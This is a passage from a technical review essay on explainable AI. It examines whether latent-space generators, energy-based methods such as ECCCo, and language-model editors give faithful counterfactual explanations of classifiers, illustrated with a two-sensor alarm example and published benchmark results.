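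O’Shaughnessy, Canal and colleagues (2020), in *Generative causal explanations of black-box classifiers*, make the code itself the explanation. They divide it into factors α, which should influence the classifier, and factors β, which help to produce realistic inputs but need not affect the classifier. Training looks for the generator that maximises

C(α, Y) + λ × D

C is the mutual information between α and the classifier's output Y, or how much knowing α reduces uncertainty about Y. D measures how closely the generated inputs match the real data, and λ sets the weight given to D. After training, a user changes one factor at a time and looks at the resulting pictures.

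They prove that this works in a simple case. If the generator and classifier are linear and the data spread equally in all directions, the best α follows the classifier's weights. It would point along (1, 3) for A and (3, 1) for B, which would distinguish them. The sensor data lie on a line, however, so the explanation would depend partly on λ, which the user chooses. A large λ would pull both factors towards (1, 1), while a small λ would allow the generator to produce readings that do not match.

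The factors also have no names, so a user might see a sleeve lengthen and a collar narrow together and have to guess what the factor represents. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues leave making factors easier to interpret to future work. Explanations for text can be more readable, because a method can replace individual words, which the user can see, instead of moving through a latent space.

### Results that depend on training

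Anyone who repeats the Latent-CF search of Balasubramanian and colleagues must first design and train an autoencoder. O’Shaughnessy and colleagues warn that a generator with too little capacity may give less effective explanations. They add factors until the generator's match with the data stops improving, then turn β factors into α factors one by one until the α factors' influence on the classifier stops growing.

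*LeapFactual* notes that generators conditioned on class information need careful design to preserve that information during training, and that each new classifier requires a newly trained generator. When two classifiers are compared this way, a difference between their explanations could therefore come from the classifiers or from the generators.

The method in *Neural Networks Decoded* (2024) trains its counterfactual generator on a small random part of the training data, for example 10 per cent, and then discards that part to save storage. Suppose 20 of 10,000 records come from a rare type of machine. There is about a 12 per cent chance that a 10 per cent sample contains none of them, and nobody can check whether it did after the sample is discarded.

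Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2026), in *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI*, point out that machine learning is highly sensitive to small changes in the training data, including the order of the examples. This applies to generators as much as to classifiers. But there is little direct evidence about how much retraining a generator with a different random seed changes the explanations it produces. The variation in DiDAE's gain between runs does not settle this, because gain also depends on retraining the classifier.

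Direct tests on under-represented groups are also scarce, but the sensor example shows what can go wrong. Suppose a few machines have a shielded first sensor that reads low, and one of them reads (0.2, 1.2). A scores this −0.2, so a direct search needs only a tiny change, to (0.22, 1.26). The decoder learned from matching readings, and the nearest pair it can produce is (0.7, 0.7). The latent search starts there and ends at (1, 1), which raises the machine's real first reading by 0.8 and lowers its second by 0.2. This explanation is valid, but it moves the second, more important reading in the wrong direction, since raising that reading is the quickest way to set off A's alarm.

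### Does a second opaque model only move the problem?

People ask for an explanation of a classifier because they cannot inspect it. If the explanation depends on a generator they cannot inspect either, they seem to need an explanation of the generator too, and then perhaps an explanation of that explanation.

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, makes a practical version of this argument, that adding an explanation model gives people two models to troubleshoot. She also argues that explanations of black boxes "must be wrong", because people could use an explanation model that matched the black box completely in its place. Even if the two models' predictions always matched, the explanation might not be faithful. For example, the explanation model might predict rearrest from race when the black box uses age and criminal record, which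 are correlated with race.

The claim that explanations must be wrong applies to models that imitate the black box. A generator does not imitate the classifier, and a counterfactual is a claim about a single input and can be exactly true. The troubleshooting problem still applies to generators, because either the classifier or the decoder might have caused the rise in the first reading at (1, 1).

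Rudin proposes using models that people can understand from the start. Her main example is COMPAS, a proprietary system that American courts use to predict reoffending from more than 130 factors. On data from Broward County in Florida, a model with three rules was about as accurate. It predicts arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three. Rudin suggests banning black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions wherever an interpretable model performs equally well. She also suggests a weaker rule requiring organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task.

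Rudin's argument is strong for tables of meaningful features. Classifiers A and B are interpretable, and anyone who can read their weights learns more from them than from any counterfactual. Her argument is weaker for photographs. She acknowledges that deep networks have greatly improved performance there and that interpretability is harder to define, though she thinks some forms of it are possible without losing accuracy. Her alternative is therefore less well established for images, where researchers most often use generators.

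Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, compare a similar regress in computer simulations to a problem in mathematics. Nobody can check every natural number, so mathematicians use methods such as induction, and then have to justify those methods. A simulation has too many steps for a person to check, so if justification required checking them all, nobody could be justified in believing the result.

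According to computational reliabilism, people can justifiably believe the results of a reliable process even if they cannot follow its steps. Evidence of reliability comes from outside the process, through tests against data, checks that the results hold when conditions change, the record of similar methods, and expert knowledge. On this view, a generator can be trustworthy without anyone explaining it, which would stop the regress of explanations.

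Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, extends the idea to machine learning and warns that accuracy is not enough. One of his examples is a network that two computer scientists trained in 2016 to separate photographs of criminals and non-criminals. It scored 0.954 out of 1 on a standard measure of how well a classifier separates two groups. Durán argues that this score does not justify concluding from someone's face that they are a criminal, because criminality is a social category and the network had no basis in the relevant science. He adds that using the network's own functions to justify its outputs would be circular.

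Evidence for a generator must also match the claim being made about it. In the sensor example, the decoder reliably produces realistic readings and the search reliably finds valid counterfactuals, but neither result shows which sensor classifier A relies on. Testing whether an explanation identifies the right sensor requires classifiers whose basis for prediction is already known, such as those Bender and colleagues trained with a planted copyright tag.

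Even if a good record is enough to justify trusting the classifier, as reliabilism holds, there may still be reason to explain it. Durán presents reliability as an alternative to transparency, but an engineer who is justified in believing an alarm because of the classifier's record may still not know which sensor most needs a backup.

### What a query can settle

Anyone with access to the classifier can check a counterfactual, however it was produced, by submitting the changed input and seeing the result. Many other explanations cannot be checked this way. The method in *FASTER-CE* (2022) relies on this check. It fits a linear boundary to the black box's predictions in an autoencoder's latent space, then moves across that boundary in small steps, querying the black box along the way and stopping only when the label changes. The final query therefore confirms the change even if the linear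 boundary is a poor approximation.

A successful query shows that this version of the classifier gives the new label to this exact input, but not which of the changes mattered. The table gives each classifier's score for the original readings, the latent counterfactual, and two further inputs, each with one of the changes undone.

| Readings | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original (0.5, 0.5) | −2 | −2 | −2 |
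| Latent counterfactual (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second change undone (1, 0.5) | −1.5 | −0.5 | −2 |
| First change undone (0.5, 1) | −0.5 | −1.5 | 0 |

The first two rows are the usual validity check, and all three classifiers give the same results there. They differ in the last two rows. Undoing the second change lowers A's score by 1.5 points and B's by only 0.5. Undoing the first doesn't lower C's score at all, so that change was unnecessary for C.

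These extra queries work because they use mismatched readings, which the decoder had excluded as unrealistic. In photographs, undoing part of a change can leave a visible seam, and the classifier may respond to the seam. A picture with 20 changed regions also has more than a million combinations to try.

Even when a counterfactual is valid, a smaller change might work. A would also sound its alarm at (0.7, 1.1), which is closer to the original readings than (1, 1). Rudin writes that a counterfactual gives a change that is sufficient but not necessary. A valid change may be adversarial. People who cannot query the classifier have to trust someone else to check that a change is valid.

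### Can a distorted explanation still give understanding?

*Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* (Fleisher, 2022) accepts that explanation models work differently from black boxes and sometimes disagree with them, but denies that this prevents the explanation models from giving real understanding. The ideal gas law falsely treats molecules as if they did not interact, but it still helps people understand how pressure, volume and temperature relate.

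Fleisher identifies three benefits of such idealisations. They make a model simple enough to grasp, they draw attention to what makes no important difference, and they isolate the pattern that people care about. He argues that LIME can provide all three. Its linear formula is simple, for example, and its pictures grey out the parts of an image that hardly affected the decision. He concedes that current methods may often fail in practice, since different methods can disagree about the same decision, but he argues that they are not bound to fail.

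A latent counterfactual offers some of the same benefits. It leaves out mismatched readings, which makes sense if the question is when the alarm sounds in normal use. But it does not show what is irrelevant. Physicists know that real molecules interact, whereas a person who sees (1, 1) cannot tell that the decoder forced the readings to match. With classifier C, the explanation presents an irrelevant change in the same way as the relevant one.

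Hatherley and colleagues add that human experts' explanations often fail to match how they reached their judgements, yet people rely on those explanations in medicine. They see no reason to hold machine explanations to a higher standard. Unlike a single generated picture, however, a doctor can answer follow-up questions. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) warns that explanations can give a black box unnecessary authority, and a convincing picture may well make this worse.

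Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, agrees with Fleisher that a false simplification can be useful, but asks for evidence that a particular one succeeds. Her example of a failure is a Dutch model of nitrogen pollution. To save computation, it assumed that nitrogen from roads spread only 5 kilometres but that nitrogen from farms spread much further, so farms received too much of the blame. By Sullivan's standard, a simplification may distort only what makes no difference to the result.

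Sullivan applies this to counterfactuals as well. She argues that choosing a few counterfactuals from many is already an idealisation, in reply to defenders who say that counterfactuals cannot be false because they come from the black box itself. Whether the idealisation succeeds depends on its purpose. A method for explaining how a model behaves can ignore real-world links between features, especially if the model ignores them too, but a method for giving someone useful advice has to take them into account.

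By this standard, direct search is better for learning how A weighs its sensors, even though its answer, (0.7, 1.1), would not occur while both sensors work. The latent answer is better for predicting when the alarm will sound on a working machine. Sullivan also wants explanations to make their limits clear to users. Here, that would mean stating that the decoder always keeps the two readings equal.

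## Does a realistic explanation describe the model or the data?

A search limited to realistic inputs can return the same explanation for two classifiers with opposite weightings, as it did for the two temperature alarms. Whether that is a failure depends on whether an explanation is supposed to describe the model or the data.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish between how convincing an explanation is to people (plausibility) and how accurately it reflects the way the model reached its decision (faithfulness). Researchers often confuse the two. A network that learns to imitate human explanations will produce plausible text, but that text may not be faithful. In Jacovi and Goldberg's example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. If the explanation is convincing but unfaithful, the judge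 may act on reasons that the model never used.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot test faithfulness by looking at explanations, because anyone who could recognise a faithful one would already understand the model. Explanations that help users make better decisions may still be unfaithful. They imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the model when the highlights looked sensible and would do better at their task, even though the highlights had nothing to do with the model's reasoning.

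*GRAIL* (Menadjiev, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier that detects thickening of the heart's main pumping chamber from a recording of a heartbeat and the patient's age and sex. Cardiologists diagnose this mainly from the height of the central spike in the recording. For 25 of 40 heartbeats, however, the patient's age contributed more to the classifier's output than any part of the recording. Replacing only the age with a typical one also shifted the output considerably. A cardiologist would probably find an explanation based on the spike more convincing than one based on age, but for those 25 heartbeats it would be less faithful to the classifier.

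### Two distributions

*Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals* begins with three searches for a counterfactual that changes a handwritten 9 into a 7. The classifier classified all three results as 7s with high confidence, so all three are valid. One looked almost exactly like the original 9, one looked like an adversarial example, and the one from REVISE, which searches the codes of a variational autoencoder, looked much more like a real 7. We therefore can't use validity to decide which of them best describes the classifier.

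The paper therefore formally defines plausibility and faithfulness. A counterfactual 7 is plausible if it fits p(x | 7), the distribution of real 7s in the data. It is faithful if it fits p_θ(x | 7), the distribution of 7s that the model has learned, where θ is the model's weights.

A classifier takes an image and returns scores, so it does not obviously contain a distribution of images. The paper derives one from the score for the target class, before the scores are turned into probabilities. It defines an input's energy as minus this score, so an input with lower energy is more typical of the class according to the model. An input's probability is proportional to e raised to the power of its score, so an image that scores 2 points higher than another is about 7.4 times as likely.

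To draw samples from this distribution, the computer starts with a random input and repeats the step

x ← x − (ε²/2) × gradient of the energy + ε × random noise

The gradient moves the input towards a higher score, and the noise keeps the samples from all settling on the same peak. The researchers ran 500 steps for each sample. The procedure uses only the classifier, so the samples show what the classifier itself treats as typical.

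In principle this can distinguish the two alarms, whose scores are x₁ + 3x₂ − 4 and 3x₁ + x₂ − 4. If each reading can lie anywhere between 0 and 2, samples for "alarm" would average (1.31, 1.67) for the first classifier and (1.67, 1.31) for the second. But the experiments used about 140 times less noise than the formula requires for steps of that size, which is a common shortcut. With so little noise, the samples for both alarms would end up at (2, 2). The experiments' samples therefore show where the model's score peaks more than how its distribution is spread.

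### Two penalties in place of a generator

The paper's method, ECCCo, searches the input features directly and minimises

prediction loss + λ₁ × distance + λ₂ × energy + λ₃ × uncertainty

The first two terms come from Wachter and colleagues' formula. The energy term moves the counterfactual towards inputs that are typical of the target class according to the model. It uses only the model's score and gradient, so the search does not have to draw samples or train an autoencoder.

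The uncertainty term uses conformal prediction, which replaces a single predicted label with a set of labels that should contain the right one a chosen share of the time, such as 90 per cent. For each of a group of labelled examples not used in training, the method calculates 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct label. It then finds the threshold that 90 per cent of these numbers fall below. If the threshold is 0.7, the set for a new input contains every label with a probability of at least 0.3. An input with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 gets one label, and an input with 0.55 and 0.45 gets both. ECCCo penalises large sets, which discourages counterfactuals whose predicted label is uncertain.

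A variant called ECCCo+ searches only along the directions in which the training data vary most. This makes the results more realistic, but it brings back a simple learned model of the data.

### The benchmark

The researchers measured unfaithfulness as a counterfactual's average distance to samples drawn from the model, and implausibility as its average distance to real examples of the target class. Lower is better for both. The table gives results on the California Housing dataset for two kinds of classifier, each an ensemble of five networks. The energy-trained networks also learned to give real examples lower energy than their own samples, which brings the model's distribution closer to the data.

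| Method | Ordinary ensemble, unfaithfulness | Ordinary ensemble, implausibility | Energy-trained ensemble, unfaithfulness | Energy-trained ensemble, implausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain search | 4.04 | 1.13 | 1.71 | 0.99 |
| REVISE | 3.96 | 0.58 | 1.39 | 0.59 |
| ECCCo | 3.69 | 1.94 | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| ECCCo+ | 3.88 | 1.20 | 1.28 | 0.60 |

For the ordinary ensemble, ECCCo's unfaithfulness was 7 per cent lower than REVISE's, but its implausibility was more than three times as high. For the energy-trained ensemble, the two methods were almost equally faithful and ECCCo was only slightly less plausible. This fits the paper's main idea that faithful counterfactuals will be realistic if the model has learned realistic patterns. The energy-trained ensemble was 86 per cent accurate, compared with 88 per cent for the ordinary one.

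REVISE scored slightly better on faithfulness than plain search, which has no generator, with the ordinary ensemble and clearly better with the energy-trained one. The paper warns that a separate generator can interfere with faithfulness, but if REVISE's autoencoder had done so here, REVISE should have scored worse than plain search. The results support the narrower claim that ECCCo was more faithful than REVISE for the ordinary ensemble.

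Results on the other data sets were mixed. REVISE was less faithful than plain search for an ordinary network on two cleanly separated clusters of points (0.50 against 0.46) and for an ordinary ensemble on German credit records (4.78 against 4.49). It was more faithful than both ECCCo and plain search for an energy-trained ensemble on lending records from Give Me Some Credit, where it scored 1.05, ECCCo 1.29 and plain search 1.40. For an ordinary network on points arranged in two circles, REVISE's valid counterfactuals scored 0.01 and ECCCo's scored 0.71. For a simple network on handwritten digits, the three methods scored almost the same, with ECCCo at 0.243, plain search at 0.247 and REVISE at 0.248.

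The California table also leaves out failed searches. REVISE found a valid counterfactual for only 74 per cent of inputs with the ordinary ensemble, while ECCCo always found one. The averages for the two methods therefore cover different sets of inputs.

### A measure close to the method's own goal

ECCCo searches for inputs with low energy, and the unfaithfulness measure gives better scores to inputs close to low-energy samples. Both depend on the same score from the same model, so ECCCo has a built-in advantage. Switching off the energy term raised ECCCo's unfaithfulness on the ordinary California ensemble from 3.69 to 4.03, almost the same as plain search. Switching off the uncertainty term instead raised it only to 3.70. The whole advantage in this case came from the energy term, which resembles the measure.

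An appendix compares the unfaithfulness of two versions of ECCCo, but the gap between them is not good evidence of circularity, because they were probably scored against different samples. A discarded version that directly minimised the distance to the model's samples scored 1.23, compared with 3.71 for the standard version. However, the discarded version still scored 1.24 with the distance term switched off. Standard ECCCo without its energy term scored 4.05, even though its counterfactuals had the same average implausibility and size of change as those of the discarded version without the distance term.

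The benchmark shows that ECCCo achieves what it was designed to do, but not that low energy is the right definition of faithfulness. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that a check on an explanation has to be independent enough to refute it. The benchmark's measure shares ECCCo's definition of faithfulness, so it cannot refute that definition.

There are reasons to doubt the definition. *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals* (2023) warns that the information a model encodes does not reveal which information it uses to make a prediction. It proposes a causal test, order-faithfulness, under which an explanation should rank changes by the size of their effect on the model's output. For the first alarm, raising the second reading by 0.1 adds 0.3 to the score, while raising the first reading by 0.1 adds only 0.1,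 so an explanation that ranks the first reading higher fails the test. A counterfactual can lie close to the model's samples without providing this ranking.

An implausible result from ECCCo is also ambiguous. The model may have learned unrealistic patterns, or the energy term may have pushed the search too far, as the researchers found it sometimes did. On the ordinary California ensemble, ECCCo's changes added up to 4.77 on average, compared with 1.05 for plain search. Both sets of counterfactuals came from the same model, and the plain ones were more realistic. A reader who saw only ECCCo's results might blame the model for a distortion caused partly by the weight on the energy term.

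### True to the model or true to the data?

Someone could object that a model's behaviour on unrealistic inputs hardly matters. If two sensors always agree, what an alarm does when they disagree will affect nobody. The training data also lacks such inputs, so the model's response to them may be an accident that would disappear with retraining. On this view, an explanation that stays close to the data leaves out nothing relevant.

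Researchers have had the same dispute about Shapley values, which divide a model's output among its input features. The method adds the features one at a time, in every possible order, and gives each feature its average effect on the output. It therefore needs values for the features not yet added. The interventional version chooses these without regard to the features already added, while the observational version uses values that usually occur with those of the added features. The observational version can require another learned model to estimate these values, and *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) cites a method that uses an autoencoder.

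The third alarm scores 4x₂ − 4 and ignores the first sensor. If both readings average 0.5 and are now 1, the score has risen from −2 to 0. The interventional version is true to the model, so it gives both points to the second reading. The observational version is true to the data and gives each reading 1 point, because learning that the first reading is 1 reveals that the second is 1 too.

The interventional version can also mislead. If a model scores 10x₁ − 9x₂ and the two inputs always match, raising both from an average of 0 to 1 raises the score by 1. The interventional values are 10 and −9, which describe the formula correctly but suggest two large opposing effects that never occur separately. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) reports that Aas, Jullum and Løland raised this objection for risk management, because the interventional version tests the model on inputs that never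 appear in the data.

Chen and colleagues argue that the right choice depends on the purpose, and give an example of each kind. In the first, a bank's applicants want to know why a particular model refused them. The researchers trained a linear model to predict loan defaults, then reset each applicant's features to their average values one at a time, starting with the features each version ranked highest. Following the interventional ranking reduced the predicted risk much faster. However, the test favoured that version, much as ECCCo's measure favours ECCCo, because the interventional value of a feature in a linear model is exactly the effect of resetting it to its average.

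In the second example, biologists want to know which genes affect a patient's response to a drug, and the model is only a means of finding out. Chen and colleagues used real measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients, but simulated the drug response from 40 of the genes so that they would know which ones mattered. Their model tended to use only a few genes from each correlated group. The observational version shared the credit among correlated genes and found more of the 40.

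Sullivan's view that a simplification must suit its purpose leads to the same conclusion for counterfactuals. Chen and colleagues recommend being true to the model for most uses of explainable AI, because the aim is usually to explain the model itself.

The objection about irrelevant inputs also assumes that people know which inputs will occur. Sensors fail, applicants lie on forms, and a hospital may start to admit patients unlike those in its records. A generator trained on past data will treat many of these cases as unrealistic.

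Jacovi and Goldberg's account of faithfulness does not settle whether mismatched readings should count. They note that many tests rely on the assumption that two models reason in the same way if they make the same predictions, so a faithful method should explain them in the same way. The first two alarms always agree when their sensors match. If only matching readings count, the assumption justifies giving both alarms the same explanation, as a latent search does. It no longer does so if mismatched readings count too, because the alarms sometimes disagree on those. Jacovi and Goldberg recommend treating faithfulness as a matter of degree that may vary across regions of the input space. A latent counterfactual could then be called faithful for working sensors and unreliable for broken ones.

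### When a better generator weakens the test

GRAIL, a method by Menadjiev and colleagues, shows how much a faithfulness score can depend on what counts as a realistic input. It divides a signal such as a heartbeat into named regions and measures how much each region contributes to a classifier's output. It removes a region by using a generator to replace it with a realistic alternative that fits the surrounding signal.

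The researchers tested whether removing the regions that an explanation ranked as most important changed the output most. A score of 1 means the ranking matched the effects of removal perfectly, and a negative score means it was closer to the reverse order. They removed regions in two ways, by substituting realistic replacements from a generator and by splicing in neutral material without trying to keep the signal realistic.

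On artificial signals, GRAIL scored 0.872 with realistic replacements and −0.184 with splices. Integrated gradients, an older method that adds up the classifier's gradients along a path from a neutral input, scored −0.288 with realistic replacements and 0.568 with splices. Each method looked faithful on one test and worse than useless on the other. On heartbeats, GRAIL had the best score with realistic replacements, but eight of the 12 other methods beat it with splices. Menadjiev and colleagues call this "teaching to the test", because a method does best when the test removes evidence the same way the method does.

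They also replaced GRAIL's usual generator, a Gaussian process, with two neural networks. A Gaussian process draws smooth random curves from an explicit formula. The table gives the scores on artificial signals.

| Generator | Score with realistic replacements | Score with splices |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | 0.662 | −0.092 |
| Variational autoencoder | 0.610 | 0.335 |
| Diffusion model | 0.430 | 0.439 |

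The more the generator relied on learning, the better GRAIL did with splices and the worse it did with realistic replacements. Menadjiev and colleagues think the neural networks produced replacements that resembled splices, which blurred the difference between the two tests. If so, a higher score is weaker evidence that the explanation holds for realistic signals, and the last column alone doesn't show that stronger generators make explanations more faithful. The evidence is limited because it comes from one artificial data set, and the diffusion model's much smaller computing budget probably lowered its first score.

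A high score does not show that the generator is good, either. The Gaussian process fit the artificial signals worse than real heartbeats, yet GRAIL's lead over other methods with realistic replacements was largest on the artificial signals. The Gaussian process's uncertainty estimates were also poor on both kinds of data. Menadjiev and colleagues therefore recommend checking the generator directly instead of judging it by the faithfulness of the explanations it helps produce.

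### Training the model to have realistic counterfactuals

If the model's distribution matched the data, a faithful counterfactual would also be plausible, and nobody would have to choose. Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Training*, try to bring this about by changing the model. Each round of training works as follows:

1. The computer picks some training examples and searches for counterfactuals that the current model assigns to another class.
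2. It compares each finished counterfactual with a real example of that class. Training lowers the energy of the real example and raises the energy of the counterfactual, so the model learns to find the real one more typical.
3. It saves an early version of each counterfactual, from a point in the search when no feature had changed much. The model learns to give these the original label, which makes it harder to fool with small changes.
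4. If a person cannot change a feature, such as age, the comparison in step 2 ignores it. This encourages the model to rely more on features that people can change.

Altmeyer and colleagues tested the method on nine data sets, using ECCCo to generate the counterfactuals. On average, the counterfactuals were 11 per cent closer to real examples than with ordinary training on California Housing, and 16 per cent closer across all nine data sets. Results were less consistent on a second measure, which compares groups of counterfactuals with groups of real examples. This measure improved by 63 per cent on California Housing, but the estimate for handwritten digits was too uncertain to show whether it improved.

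Protecting features also had mixed effects. With age fixed, the changes needed for a valid counterfactual shrank by 66 per cent on Give Me Some Credit but grew by 18 per cent on records of credit-card clients. The researchers suggest that more realistic counterfactuals sometimes require larger changes, which can outweigh the benefit. On Give Me Some Credit, the retrained model was more sensitive to age than the ordinary one, with a score of 0.71 compared with 0.16, although step 4 was meant to make it less sensitive.

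Using ECCCo to generate counterfactuals during training generally improved plausibility more than using REVISE did. Altmeyer and colleagues argue that a model cannot learn much from counterfactuals that depend largely on a separate autoencoder. The result is indirect evidence that REVISE's counterfactuals contain less information about the model. However, the main evaluation also used ECCCo to generate the test counterfactuals, which may have favoured models trained with it.

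Counterfactual training is useful to an organisation that can replace its model. A bank could use it to give future applicants more realistic counterfactuals without adding a generator. But like any retraining, it cannot explain decisions the old model has already made.

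## For text, do latent-space methods and language models beat simple word changes?

A search for counterfactuals can change a text one word at a time. If a sentiment classifier labels "This is a good article" positive and "This is a poor article" negative, readers can see which word made the difference. But careless swaps produce ungrammatical or nonsensical sentences, so researchers have turned to learned generators.

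In *Does It Make Sense to Explain a Black Box With Another Black Box?*, Delaunay, Galárraga and Largouët (2024) compared methods that edit words with methods that edit a sentence's latent code, to test whether the generators are worth the added opacity.

### From masked words to latent codes

A word-changing method treats a text as a grid of zeros and ones, with a row for every word in the vocabulary and a column for every position in the text. To replace "good" with "poor", it subtracts 1 from the entry for "good" in the fourth column and adds 1 to the entry for "poor". All the other entries stay the same. A latent-space method instead computes

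new text = decode(encode(text) + noise)

The decoder writes the whole sentence afresh, so even a little noise can change every word.

Delaunay and colleagues divide the methods into four groups along a spectrum. With fully transparent methods, a person can follow both the change and the reason for it. SEDC, for example, masks the words the classifier is most sensitive to. Another, Growing Net, which the researchers wrote for the study, takes replacements from WordNet, a database that links words to their synonyms, opposites, and broader and narrower terms. Growing Net makes 2,000 copies of the text and replaces one random word in each, then two, and so on until the classifier gives some copy a different label. It then returns the relabeled copy closest in meaning to the original.

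Partially transparent methods also change words, but a learned model suggests the replacements. Growing Language, also written for the study, first tries words whose numerical representations in a language model are similar to the original word's. If none of them changes the label, it tries less similar words.

Partially opaque methods work in a latent space but give the user some control. Polyjuice, for example, is a version of the language model GPT-2 trained on pairs of sentences and their counterfactuals, and the user can steer it with a code such as "negation". *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) notes that the classifier being explained is used only to filter the finished sentences, which makes it doubtful how much they explain about it.

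xSPELLS and cfGAN are both fully opaque methods. xSPELLS encodes a text with a variational autoencoder, adds random noise to the encoding and decodes the result. cfGAN, which Robeer, Bex and Feelders (2021) introduced in *Generating Realistic Natural Language Counterfactuals*, combines a generative adversarial network with representations from BERT, a language model that many text classifiers build on.

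### One sentence about Polanski

In an example from Delaunay and colleagues, each method had to turn a positive sentence from a film review, "This is one of Polanski's best films", into a negative one.

| Method | Type | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SEDC | Fully transparent | This is one of (three masked words) |
| Growing Net | Fully transparent | This is one of Polanski's ill films |
| Growing Language | Partially transparent | This is one of Polanski's worst films |
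| Polyjuice | Partially opaque | This is one of Polanski's worst movies |
| cfGAN | Fully opaque | this is one of shot kingdom intelligence's all |
| xSPELLS | Fully opaque | No counterfactual |

Growing Language gives the answer most people would expect, and its only change suggests that the word "best" mattered. Polyjuice also changes "films" to "movies", which probably made no difference. A reader learns almost nothing from cfGAN's sentence because it replaces most of the content with unrelated words. SEDC shows that the last three words together mattered, but not which of them did.

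Word changes can be strange too. To flip the label of the headline "Obama To Apply For Political Asylum In Moneygall", Growing Net changed "Apply" to "hold" and Growing Language changed "Political" to "Hilarious". These edits resemble adversarial examples, but the reader can see which word flipped the label. xSPELLS returned "why most states are struggling to", which shares no content with the original.

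*Explaining text classifiers through progressive neighborhood approximation with realistic samples* (2023) shows similar drift for the review "i love this story". One of xSPELLS's counterfactuals was "just terrible music and". ABELE, which fits a decision tree to latent codes, gave the same garbled sentence about classic CDs four times as an example with the original label.

### Six methods on three tasks

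The experiment covered fake-news headlines, the sentiment of film reviews and spam in text messages. For each task, Delaunay and colleagues trained a random forest, a simple neural network and a classifier based on DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. They then ran each explanation method on 100 texts for each classifier. The table gives the share of labels flipped, averaged over the three classifiers, and the range of average running times.

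| Method | Headlines flipped | Reviews flipped | Spam data flipped | Seconds per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEDC | 92% | 94% | 48% | 12–31 |
| Growing Net | 86% | 95% | 52% | 1–11 |
| Growing Language | 82% | 92% | 45% | 34–88 |
| Polyjuice | 23% | 31% | 16% | 29–82 |
| xSPELLS | 74% | 86% | 95% | 16–219 |
| cfGAN | 13% | 49% | 7% | 1 |

cfGAN's flip rates for individual classifiers ranged from 0.03 to 0.50. Its best results, on film reviews, are less impressive than they look. If the two labels are equally common, a generator that ignored the review and always wrote something negative would also flip about half of them. cfGAN was fast once trained, but training took between 4,300 and 6,755 seconds for each data set. Polyjuice's low rates are unsurprising for a method that never consults the classifier, and Delaunay and colleagues acknowledge that its designers had other uses in mind.

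xSPELLS did far better than the word-changing methods on spam, with flip rates of 0.91 to 0.98. Text messages are full of abbreviations and special characters, which are hard to replace from a dictionary. However, xSPELLS's answers were also the furthest from the originals. It turned an invitation to win a DVD player in a quiz into a string beginning "you were your each re not supposed and collect". That output is a valid counterfactual, but it does not show which part of the invitation looked like spam.

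Delaunay and colleagues measured the closeness of two texts by the number of edits needed to turn one into the other and by the similarity of their meanings, computed with a language model. Growing Net did well on both measures. Polyjuice's results varied widely, and SEDC had to mask more words when the classifier was more complex.

Delaunay and colleagues measured fluency with a GPT model, as how predictable each word was from the words before it. cfGAN had the best score, Growing Net, Growing Language and xSPELLS were about equal, and SEDC and Polyjuice did worst. cfGAN's score is hard to reconcile with the "shot kingdom intelligence" sentence. One possible reason is that the average includes only successful counterfactuals, which for cfGAN on spam with DistilBERT would mean about three texts. Robeer and colleagues reported that cfGAN beat four other methods on human judgements of naturalness,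 but Delaunay and colleagues didn't use human judges, so their study can't confirm or contradict this.

The texts were also short, with averages of 12 to 21 words, and the generators predate modern chatbots. Delaunay and colleagues wrote two of the three word-changing methods and ran the three most opaque methods with default settings that may not have suited these data sets. But the main result does not depend on their own methods, because SEDC, which dates from 2014, flipped about as many labels as theirs did. The experiment is good evidence that a latent space is unnecessary for short headlines and reviews. It is weaker evidence for long documents, where a word-by-word search has many more combinations to try.

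### Letting a language model suggest the words

McAleese and Keane (2024), in *A Comparative Analysis of Counterfactual Explanation Methods for Text Classifiers*, tested newer generators on a BERT classifier. They used 1,000 examples from each of two tasks, judging the sentiment of film reviews and deciding whether a sentence answers a question.

Two of the methods replace words. HotFlip, originally an adversarial attack, uses the classifier's gradient to find the replacements with the largest effect, without checking whether they make sense. CLOSS first uses a language model to find words that would fit each position, then uses the gradient to choose among them. The other methods are Polyjuice and two versions of FIZLE. FIZLE, from *Zero-shot LLM-guided Counterfactual Generation* (2024), prompts a general-purpose language model, here GPT-4 Turbo, to edit the text. In the two-step version,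 the model first lists the important words, then changes as few of them as it can.

Perplexity in the table measures fluency. It is roughly the number of equally likely words GPT-2 would be choosing between at each position, so lower is better.

| Method | Reviews flipped | Reviews, perplexity | Questions flipped | Questions, perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotFlip | 63% | 653 | 88% | 132 |
| CLOSS | 96% | 489 | 99% | 102 |
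| Polyjuice | 35% | 139 | 39% | 80 |
| FIZLE, direct | 88% | 277 | 42% | 69 |
| FIZLE, two steps | 85% | 312 | 26% | 80 |

CLOSS flipped the most labels on both tasks, but the language models produced more fluent text. Polyjuice was the most fluent method on film reviews here, although it was among the least fluent in Delaunay and colleagues' experiment. Its fluency here is partly due to how heavily it rewrote the reviews, since a language model can make a text more predictable by discarding the original wording.

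GPT-4 Turbo's results probably differ between tasks because it has no access to the classifier's workings. It makes the edit that should change the answer under its own reading of the task. People, GPT-4 Turbo and BERT mostly treat the same words as signs of a negative review, so the edit usually works. But they may use different evidence to decide whether a sentence answers a question, and then the edit often fails. A successful flip therefore shows that the classifier's output matches a sensible reading of the new text, but such edits tend to miss unusual patterns that the classifier relies on.

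### Trying again until the label changes

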